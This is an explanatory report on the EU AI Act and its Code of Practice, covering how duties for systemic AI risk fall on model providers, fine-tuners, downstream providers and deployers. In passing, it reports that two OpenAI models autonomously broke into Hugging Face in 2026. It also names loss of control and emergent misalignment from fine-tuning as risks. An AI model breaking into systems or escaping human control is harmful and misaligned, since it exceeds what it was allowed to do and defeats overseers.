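# How responsibility for systemic AI risks is shared under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

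## What is a systemic AI risk, and which actors can affect it?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and contains two sets of rules. The first covers AI systems, the finished products that people use, and is stricter for more dangerous uses. According to the European Commission's overview page *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring, and classes other uses as "high-risk", such as AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs. The second set covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which chatbots and many other products run. Companies that provide the most capable of these models must also deal with "systemic risk", a term that European law had earlier applied to the financial system.

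These companies do not control everything that happens to a model after its release. Other firms retrain it, connect it to tools and sell products based on it, and each of these steps can raise or lower the risk.

### Models and systems

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It becomes a system only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface" (AI Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*). ChatGPT, for example, is a system that was powered by the model GPT-3.5 in early 2023.

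The Act does not define AI models in general, only general-purpose AI models. *Article 3* defines these as models that show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines classes a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) and can generate language, images or video.

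The line between an AI model and an AI system is hard to draw in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) collects 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" from academic papers and from more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Many of these definitions are vague about where a model ends and a system begins. The paper proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

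This boundary can determine who is held responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an application built on another company's model, of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault because components they had added around the model had elicited the output. The ruling has no force in Europe, but whenever a product built on someone else's model does harm, European authorities will face the same factual question of whether the model or the added components caused it.

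### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3 of the Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Its definition of *systemic* risk adds three conditions.

A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that meets it today may not meet it later. Read literally, the definition also excludes any harm that a much weaker model could cause just as well.

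The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model with few users can therefore meet this condition if the harm it might cause is serious enough.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning all the actors involved from a model's development to its use. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a systematic bias in a leading language model, which leads to the same error in hiring, lending and content moderation because products in all three fields run on that model.

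Systemic risk concerns models and is separate from the "high-risk" label, which applies to systems. A surgical tool that uses a small, unremarkable model can still be high-risk, while most products built on a model that poses systemic risk may be harmless.

Since capabilities are difficult to measure, the Act uses computing power as a proxy. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model, and in early 2025 the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros. A provider can try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, as the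 law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be the deciding factor. It can also change the threshold itself.

Critics object to the 10^25 training-compute threshold for opposite reasons. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules, and warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. Hacker and colleagues worry more about what it misses, such as a smaller AI system embedded in critical infrastructure. Both criticisms have merit because training compute is at best evidence of what a model can do. It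 doesn't show where the model is used, and other companies hold most of that information.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act sets out the duties on systemic risk in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the detail. The Code is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risk, and "the Code" below means that chapter unless otherwise noted.

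The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to chair the drafting of the Code. The process took nine months and several drafts, on which AI companies, civil society groups and other experts commented. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*) but appeared on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, later confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

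Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign. The Commission's list as of September 2026 has 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list is longer than the number of companies with systemic-risk models would suggest, partly because companies without such models may also sign. The safety chapter is optional for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code.

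xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Code's safety chapter. TechInformed reports that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", and it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta did not sign any of the Code, objecting, according to Euronews, that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. It had still not signed when Soares (2026) wrote *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Act still applies to Meta, but the company has made none of the Code's commitments to work with other organisations on risk.

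The legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, its AI Office, which supervises these providers, could hold what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" but could not impose fines. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's chairs named in July 2025 as examples of the class. Newer models have had to comply from release.

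### The risks on the list

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, names four risks that a signatory must assess for every model in the class:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials, or makes the result worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
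- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

One event can involve several of these risks. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, working autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Soares cites experts who considered the break-in both a cyberattack and a loss of control.

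A signatory must also look beyond these four risks. The Code sets out five wider types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, threats to privacy, discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power. The signatory lists the risks that could arise under these types and determines which are systemic.

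The Code requires less scrutiny of risks to fundamental rights than of biological weapons risks. A signatory must always assess whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, but it must analyse discrimination in depth only if its own review concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk of that model. Under the Code, one of the essential characteristics of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. Most discrimination by AI would probably not meet this criterion, since less capable models can also be biased.

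Hacker and colleagues object to this condition in the Act itself. They see no good reason why large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They point out that the study of systemic risk in finance has long focused much more on how institutions interact than on the properties of any one institution. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on large online platforms, which lists negative effects on fundamental rights as a separate category of systemic risk.

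The Code's chairs take nearly the opposite view. They asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities, a limit they regard as the core of the Act's definition. The Act's separate rules on high-risk systems support their position, since those rules cover biased hiring software. But EU lawmakers have postponed them, and for uses such as recruitment they now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act itself does rather little about a biased model in a recruitment tool, which strengthens the critics' point. The Code's drafters could have given rights more prominence, but they had no power to remove a condition that legislators wrote into the law.

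### From the provider to the patient

A hypothetical example shows who can affect these risks. A company trains a large language model and releases it. A second company fine-tunes the model by training it further on medical texts. A software firm builds the fine-tuned model into a program that summarises patients' records and suggests treatments, and a hospital buys the program for its doctors.

The first company is the **provider**, which developed the model, or had it developed, and placed it on the EU market under its own name. (The Act also uses "provider" for those who offer AI systems, but here it means only the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk.) Only the provider knows the training data in full and has tested the model without its safeguards. It can retrain the model, teach it to refuse dangerous requests or decide not to release it. After release, it can monitor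 use and cut off abusers if customers access the model through its own servers, but not if they download it. Even with good monitoring, it may not know that a hospital is involved. The Code allows for this by having signatories document how their model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

The company that fine-tunes the model is a **downstream modifier**. It knows what it added and can measure how the model's behaviour changed. It can make the model more careful about drug doses, but can also damage the original safeguards, on purpose or by accident, without the provider finding out.

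The software firm is a **downstream provider**, a company that builds a model into a system and offers that system. It decides which records the program can open, whether it can place an order with the pharmacy, and whether a doctor has to approve each step. The Code lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk, so this firm controls some of the factors that the model provider must assess. One company can be both the model provider and the downstream provider, as OpenAI is when it puts its own model into ChatGPT.

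The hospital is a **deployer** because it uses an AI system under its own authority and in a professional capacity. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash at home is not a deployer. Unlike anyone further up the supply chain, the hospital can see whether the suggestions are right for real patients and whether tired doctors still check them. It can retrain its staff, restrict the program or switch it off, but it cannot repair the model.

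The Act does not count the patients as "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and others in the trade. Patients may be the first to notice that something is wrong, for instance when a new prescription makes them ill at home. They can complain or refuse treatment, but they can change very little else.

A systemic risk is hard to recognise from most of these positions. The hospital sees one bad suggestion and may take it for a local fault. If four hundred hospitals get the same bad suggestion, the cause is probably the model, but nobody will know this until someone collects and compares the reports. The provider is usually the only company that could then correct the model for everyone. Hacker and colleagues also describe failures that even the provider would miss, in which models from several companies, trained on similar data, go wrong in the same way at the same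 time, and each provider sees only its own part.

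## Whom does the AI Act make responsible for systemic risk?

The Act places every systemic-risk duty on the model's provider, even though software firms, fine-tuners and hospitals hold much of the information about how the model behaves in use. These organisations have duties of their own, but most concern high-risk uses and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The four duties in Article 55

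Article 55(1) lists four duties and names only "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as responsible for them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the article with recitals 114 and 115, the paragraphs of the Act's preamble that explain it.

Under point (a), the provider must evaluate its model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes running and documenting adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The testing must aim to find and reduce systemic risks, so good scores on general benchmarks are not enough. Under Recital 114, providers should do this in particular before they first release a model, and may use their own staff or independent outsiders as testers.

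Point (b) is the broadest. It requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. Most use takes place in other companies' products. In the hospital example, the provider must consider the risks of a program it did not write, in a hospital it may not know about. It doesn't have to prevent every bad suggestion there, since "at Union level" points to harm on a much larger scale. But if the same fault could appear in hundreds of hospitals, the provider must look for it.

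Point (c) requires the provider to track and document serious incidents, and to report them and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Recital 115 covers incidents that happen despite a provider's efforts to prevent them, so a provider that assessed the risks carefully must still report. These incidents, too, will often happen outside the provider's own premises.

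Finally, point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to recital 115, providers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and attempts to get around safety measures. Providers can come closer to fulfilling this duty alone than any of the others, although many rent their servers from cloud companies, which have no duties under Article 55.

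There is a good argument for placing these duties on the company that makes the model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training and passes them on to every system built on it, while no single application reveals them. Few other governments have acted on this argument. The survey compares the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, so it excludes the United States and China. It found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models. Where duties exist, they mostly fall on deployers, purchasers and online platforms. The survey also cites the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, who disagrees and thinks states without a leading developer can achieve more by governing how companies deploy models.

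### Is cooperation a duty?

Recital 114 says that providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example by adopting risk-management policies, carrying out post-market monitoring, taking measures throughout the model's life, and "cooperating with relevant actors along the AI value chain". Article 55 does not mention cooperation with anyone in the value chain.

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which the legislators give their reasons. They do not bind anyone on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as the reference page *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A recital can therefore help settle what an ambiguous article means, but it cannot create a duty that the articles lack. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to let a recital override the text of an article.

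Cooperation is therefore a way for the provider to fulfil its duties, not a separate duty. Recital 114 fits this reading, since it gives cooperation as one example among several.

In practice, a provider may find it hard to comply without cooperating with others. One that never asked its customers how they use its model would struggle to show that it had assessed the risks of that use, and the Commission could cite recital 114 as a guide to what a proper assessment involves. But the breach would then be the poor assessment, not the lack of cooperation. A provider that learned enough from its own monitoring could comply without any partners.

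Elsewhere, the Act does contain binding duties to cooperate. Article 53(3) requires model providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, and Article 25 requires companies to help each other when one of them is responsible for a high-risk system. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They made breaches of the duties in Article 25 punishable by fines but left Article 55 unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms. This makes it difficult to argue that they regard cooperation on systemic risk as compulsory.

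The recital is also addressed only to providers. It encourages them to cooperate with "relevant actors" but places no expectation on those actors. If a software firm refuses to tell the provider how its product uses the model, the provider cannot invoke Article 55 against the firm. The provider can require such reporting in its contracts and cut off customers who don't comply, but it cannot cut off those who have downloaded the model. In either case, the provider must still assess the risk.

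### What the other companies owe

The Act does require model providers to pass information in the other direction, to the companies that build on their models. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 53*, a model provider must give these downstream providers enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's acceptable-use policy and licence, the kinds and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate it, and information about the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt, but not for models with systemic risk.

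The model's provider must also keep fuller technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, but under Article 53 only the AI Office and national authorities can ask for it. Trade secret protection also limits what downstream providers receive. A software firm building on a model may therefore learn what the model can do without seeing how it performed in the tests for systemic risk.

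Article 25 deals with a different problem, namely who counts as the provider of a high-risk *system* after it has changed hands. According to the European Commission's current text of *Article 25*, a company takes over this role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that takes a general-purpose chatbot and sets it to ranking job applicants could become a provider in this last way. (The test for becoming the provider of a *model* is separate, and according to the European Commission a company that modifies one meets it only in exceptional cases.)

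The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider. It must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can easily add such a sentence to its terms of use, and many probably will.

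Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is not obvious how a company that lets anyone download its model can make a written agreement with each user who builds a high-risk system, so the licence may have to serve as the agreement.

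The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies that need such an agreement. In March, Bertuzzi's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (2026) described the plan as extending cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. However, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, had read the older text as already covering models as a kind of component. On that reading, the new words only clarify the text. The fines are the more important change because suppliers previously had less reason to comply with the duty.

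The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer") to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents to the provider first. Article 26 does not require the deployer to contact the company that made the underlying model, and the deployer may not know which company that is.

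The duties in Articles 25 and 26 depend on whether a *system* is high-risk, which is determined by its purpose rather than the model it uses. A software agent that writes and runs code at thousands of firms may well fall outside the high-risk categories, even if it runs on one of the most powerful models. The agent's developer and users would then have no duties under Articles 25 and 26, and Article 55 would still apply only to the model's provider.

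The high-risk rules have not started to apply either. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for products covered by EU safety law. The amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

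By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing law on products such as medical devices already gives equal or better protection. It can then further limit certain duties under the Act, including those in Article 25, but not deployers' duties under Article 26.

| Actor | Duty | Legal basis | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Article 55(1) | 2 August 2025 |
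| The same provider | Give downstream providers information about the model | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII | 2 August 2025 |
| Company that rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system so that it is high-risk | Take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider | Article 25(1) | 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Original provider of that system | Supply documentation, disclose known failures, give access for testing | Article 25(2) | Same dates |
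| Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including model providers | Agree in writing on information, access and assistance | Article 25(4) | Same dates |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor the system, keep logs, report risks and incidents | Article 26 | Same dates |

The Act's bans on certain practices already apply to downstream companies. The amending law added a ban, with effect from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and it divides responsibility between the companies that offer these systems and those that deploy them. A company that offers a system breaks the rule if it intends the system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose.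 Article 55 contains no comparable division for systemic risk.

### What signing the Code is worth

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show they meet their duties. They can follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law then presumes they comply, as far as the standard covers those duties. Until such a standard is published, they can rely on a code of practice. Providers that use neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

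Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Article 55(2) mentions that presumption only in its sentence on harmonised standards, and Recital 41 of the 2026 amending law states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The recital cites Article 54(2), apparently meaning Article 55(2). Descriptions of the Code sometimes treat it like a standard anyway. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, a guide written before the Code's content was decided, told readers that following it would serve as a "presumption of conformity".

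In a dispute, the Commission would have to rebut a presumption of compliance if the provider had followed a harmonised standard, whereas a signatory of the Code has only a recognised way to argue that it complied. The Code states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that consulted all the right people and still overlooked an obvious risk could therefore be in breach of Article 55.

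Signing still has advantages. The Commission promised companies that follow the Code a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways, according to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. A company that did not sign, such as Meta, has the same four duties, but it must design its own way of meeting them and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. The Code does not bind Meta, but the Commission will probably compare Meta's approach with the Code's.

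The original Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding decision on how to apply a law) and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not define that phrase, and its effect on companies that had not signed the code was uncertain. The amending law removed this power. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have such limited legal effect.

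The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, and publish its conclusion. In answers about another code, on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission says that this single assessment will have the same legal effects as the earlier procedure. Little has changed for signatories, but the Commission can no longer extend the Code's reach to non-signatories by declaring it generally valid. It keeps a separate power to set common rules if a code proves inadequate, because the amendment replaced only paragraph 6 of Article 56.

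### Carey's objection

All four duties depend on what counts as a systemic risk, and some scholars doubt that the Act gives a usable definition. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the legislators did not know what the most capable models might do and turned that uncertainty into a legal category. In finance, systemic risk has a fairly settled meaning, the risk that one institution's failure will cause others that depend on it to fail. The Act's definition also covers harms that arise when a model interacts with the outside world, such as damage to democracy or deeper inequality, and these are much harder to define or measure.

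Carey sees three consequences. The law makes scientific uncertainty permanent by building it into a legal test. It leaves the providers it is meant to restrain to decide much of what the risk consists of. And because it treats models and systems separately, a product can turn a model's systemic risk into actual harm and still escape close oversight if its use is not on the high-risk list. Carey wants general-purpose AI to be regulated, but worries that the Act gives the appearance of control and that people will trust a model because its provider has complied with rules whose content remains unsettled.

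The complaint about delegation is weaker now that the Code has appeared, because signatories cannot opt out of the four risks it names. But they have considerable freedom over other risks, and a provider that has not signed starts with only the broad wording of the Act. In either case, the Commission can reject the provider's initial judgement.

There is also a case for a flexible definition, since a fixed list of dangers from 2024 could easily have missed the autonomous break-ins of 2026. Legislators often use broad terms and leave authorities and courts to clarify them over time, but that process has barely begun for the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduces the first scholarly commentary devoted to these provisions. Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says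 that many of the most consequential ones "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". This supports Carey's diagnosis, though the commentary treats the ambiguity as something lawyers can identify and gradually reduce.

Carey's point about the blind spot is the hardest to answer. Point (b) of Article 55 covers risks from use, but only through the model's provider, who may not know that a dangerous product exists. So although one can argue that no such product lies completely outside the Act, the company that built it can leave the problem to the provider.

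### A biology model outside the rules

In the blind spot Carey describes, at least the model's provider has duties, but for some specialised models nobody may have any, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026). ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for developing medicines and vaccines, but it might also help someone make a biological weapon. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though they describe these judgements as subjective. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the larger ones are available only through the company's servers, with safety filters.

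Article 55 can apply only to general-purpose models, and the Act does not say whether great versatility within one field is enough to qualify. Qureshi and colleagues find support for both answers. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as sufficiently general, and the smallest version of the protein model ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But the examples in Recital 99 involve text, audio, images or video. The Commission's guidelines weigh against including such specialized models. Their criterion is whether a model can generate language, images or video, and they list models of weather or other physical systems as examples outside the rules.

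A chatbot that can discuss virology may be subject to these rules while a model made for designing proteins is not, even though the Act's preamble mentions biological weapons as a systemic risk.

The paper says that even the smallest ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model, but that figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. With the 771 billion units that the paper cites, the smallest version would have taken only about 6.5 × 10^21. Unless EvolutionaryScale trained it on the same data many times over, this version, which anyone can download, also falls below the threshold. The legal gap would then be wider than the paper suggests, because changing the language criterion alone would not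 make this version count as a general-purpose model.

The Commission's guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and do not bind the courts, so it could still decide that a model like ESM3 is general-purpose. Only then could it designate the model as posing systemic risk, because the Act limits designation to general-purpose models. It could do so even though the model's training compute is below 10^25 operations. The Act's criteria for designation include the types of input and output a model handles, and they give biological sequences as an example.

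Others doubt that the gap is dangerous. In 2025 work cited by Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and others concluded that current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk of an attack, but acknowledged that there are few robust ways to measure that risk. The Act may also cover some of the risk indirectly. If a large language model can operate a protein-design tool, the model's provider has to consider what the two can do together, because the Code lists access to tools among the sources of systemic risk. This requirement would not cover an expert who downloads ESM3 and uses it without a chatbot.

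## When does a company that changes or builds on a model become responsible for it?

Article 55 places its duties on a model's provider, so a company that retrains someone else's model needs to know whether it has become the provider of a new one. Recital 97 mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new models, but no article specifies how large the change has to be. The working answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

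### The one-third test

Most fine-tuning does not make a company a provider. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because these qualities are hard to measure, the Commission added an indicative test of whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

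For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model on medical texts with 10^22 operations uses 1/2,000 of the threshold, so it has none of the duties in Article 55.

The Commission set the limit as a share of the compute used to train the original model because training a large model on a given set of documents takes more compute than training a small one. Under a fixed limit, the same change would therefore have been more likely to exceed the limit on a large model.

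A modifier may not know how much computing power was used to train the original model. Providers must record this figure in the documentation they keep for the authorities, but the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines does not list it among the information downstream companies receive. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal or rule-of-thumb threshold.

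| Original model | Line for the modifier (operations) | Where a run of 10^22 operations falls |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, figure known | 2 × 10^25 | 2,000 times below |
| Systemic-risk model, figure unknown | about 3.3 × 10^24 | about 330 times below |
| Other general-purpose model, figure unknown | about 3.3 × 10^22 | about 3 times below |

In the example, the threshold is one-sixth as high if the company doesn't know the original model's training compute. A company planning a very large modification therefore has good reason to ask the provider for the number, or to estimate it using the methods in the guidelines' annex, which allows an error of 30%.

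When the figure is known, the test's threshold can be strangely high. In the example, it is twice the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so a company could use 1.5 × 10^25 operations to retrain the model and still not meet the test. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet it and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

There is another gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second company adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the first company's model was below it, and the second company used only 22% of the original compute, which is less than one-third. The Commission's consultation draft would have made the second company a provider if the combined compute crossed the threshold for the first time. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*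 (2025), supported that rule because it would have stopped companies from splitting up a model's development to avoid the duties. The final guidelines omit the rule from their section on modifiers. The Commission could still argue that the second company had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third test is only indicative, but it would have to prove this case by case.

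### What the new provider takes on

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties are limited to its own change. It must document what it altered, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.

If a company's changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks and carry out all four duties in Article 55. The Commission's FAQ is misleading because it describes the obligations for significant modifications as limited to documenting the change, which is true of the documentation duties but not of Article 55. A company could try to rely on recital 109, which says that a modifier's obligations "should be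 limited to that modification or fine-tuning". That limit would be hard to apply to safety testing, because any test of the modified model measures the combined effects of the old and new training.

The guidelines place heavier duties on the modifier because, in the Commission's view, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. The modifier therefore has to assess this itself. The same reasoning implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own assessment.

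Sometimes it is unclear who modified a model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, without handing over its weights (the numbers set by training). Under the guidelines, whether the provider or the customer counts as the modifier depends on the case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If the provider counts as the modifier, the modified model is a further stage of its existing model, and the provider's duties continue.

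### Responsibility without retraining

A company that releases a model it paid another company to develop is the model's provider, even though it did not train the model. A company that uploads its own model to someone else's online repository remains the provider, and the repository does not take over its duties. When several organisations build a model together as a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

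Under the guidelines, a company places a model on the market if it offers the model through an API, as a download or in a chatbot. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU, so a company that never offers its model to customers may still be a provider.

When another company builds a product on a model, the original company normally remains the model's provider, as in the hospital example. This applies even if the original company supplied the model only outside the EU and the software firm brought it into the EU as part of a product.

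There is an exception if the original company has excluded the distribution and use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products meant for the EU. In that case, the firm that brings a product containing the model to the EU becomes the model's provider. The software firm would then owe all four duties for a systemic-risk model that it did not train and may not have altered. It would have to assess the model's dangers without knowing its training data. The original company would presumably not owe the firm the documentation that downstream providers normally receive, because it would not be the model's provider under the Act.

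The exception sensibly protects foreign companies that have done their best to stay out of the EU. Without it, a customer who ignored such a company's terms could make it responsible there. The exception also gives European firms a strong reason not to build on models whose makers refuse to comply. But its legal basis is weak. Under Article 3, a provider must have developed the model or had it developed. A firm that takes a finished model from someone else has done neither, so a court might decide that the Commission has interpreted the definition too broadly.

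Hacker and Holweg argue that Article 25's rule on rebranding high-risk systems should also apply to models. In their example, a company that gives its staff a tool built on GPT-4 and calls it "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the model's provider, but could avoid this by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". The guidelines contain no such case. Rebranding would be an odd basis for assigning responsibility for systemic risk, since a model's name doesn't affect who can make it safer.

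### Why compute is a poor measure of added risk

The Commission set the threshold high to protect innovation. Its FAQ says this lets the "vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. A much lower threshold could have imposed Article 55's obligations on small firms that adapt a model for one trade and lack the staff and equipment to test it for biological or cyber risks. Compute is also fairly easy to count, but the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it is probably a worse proxy for the risk that a modification adds.

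The number of operations measures how much further training a model received, but not how that training changed it. Small changes can weaken a model's safeguards while using far less than a third of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg point to research on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. Other changes, such as new standing instructions, different filters or a connection to a database, need no training.

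Hacker and Holweg also describe a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. A chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the company has no duties under the high-risk rules, and the original provider may never learn what it did. Hacker and Holweg use this example to show that the Act must cover at least some companies that modify models. It is an equally good argument against a high compute threshold, because such a company would almost certainly not reach it.

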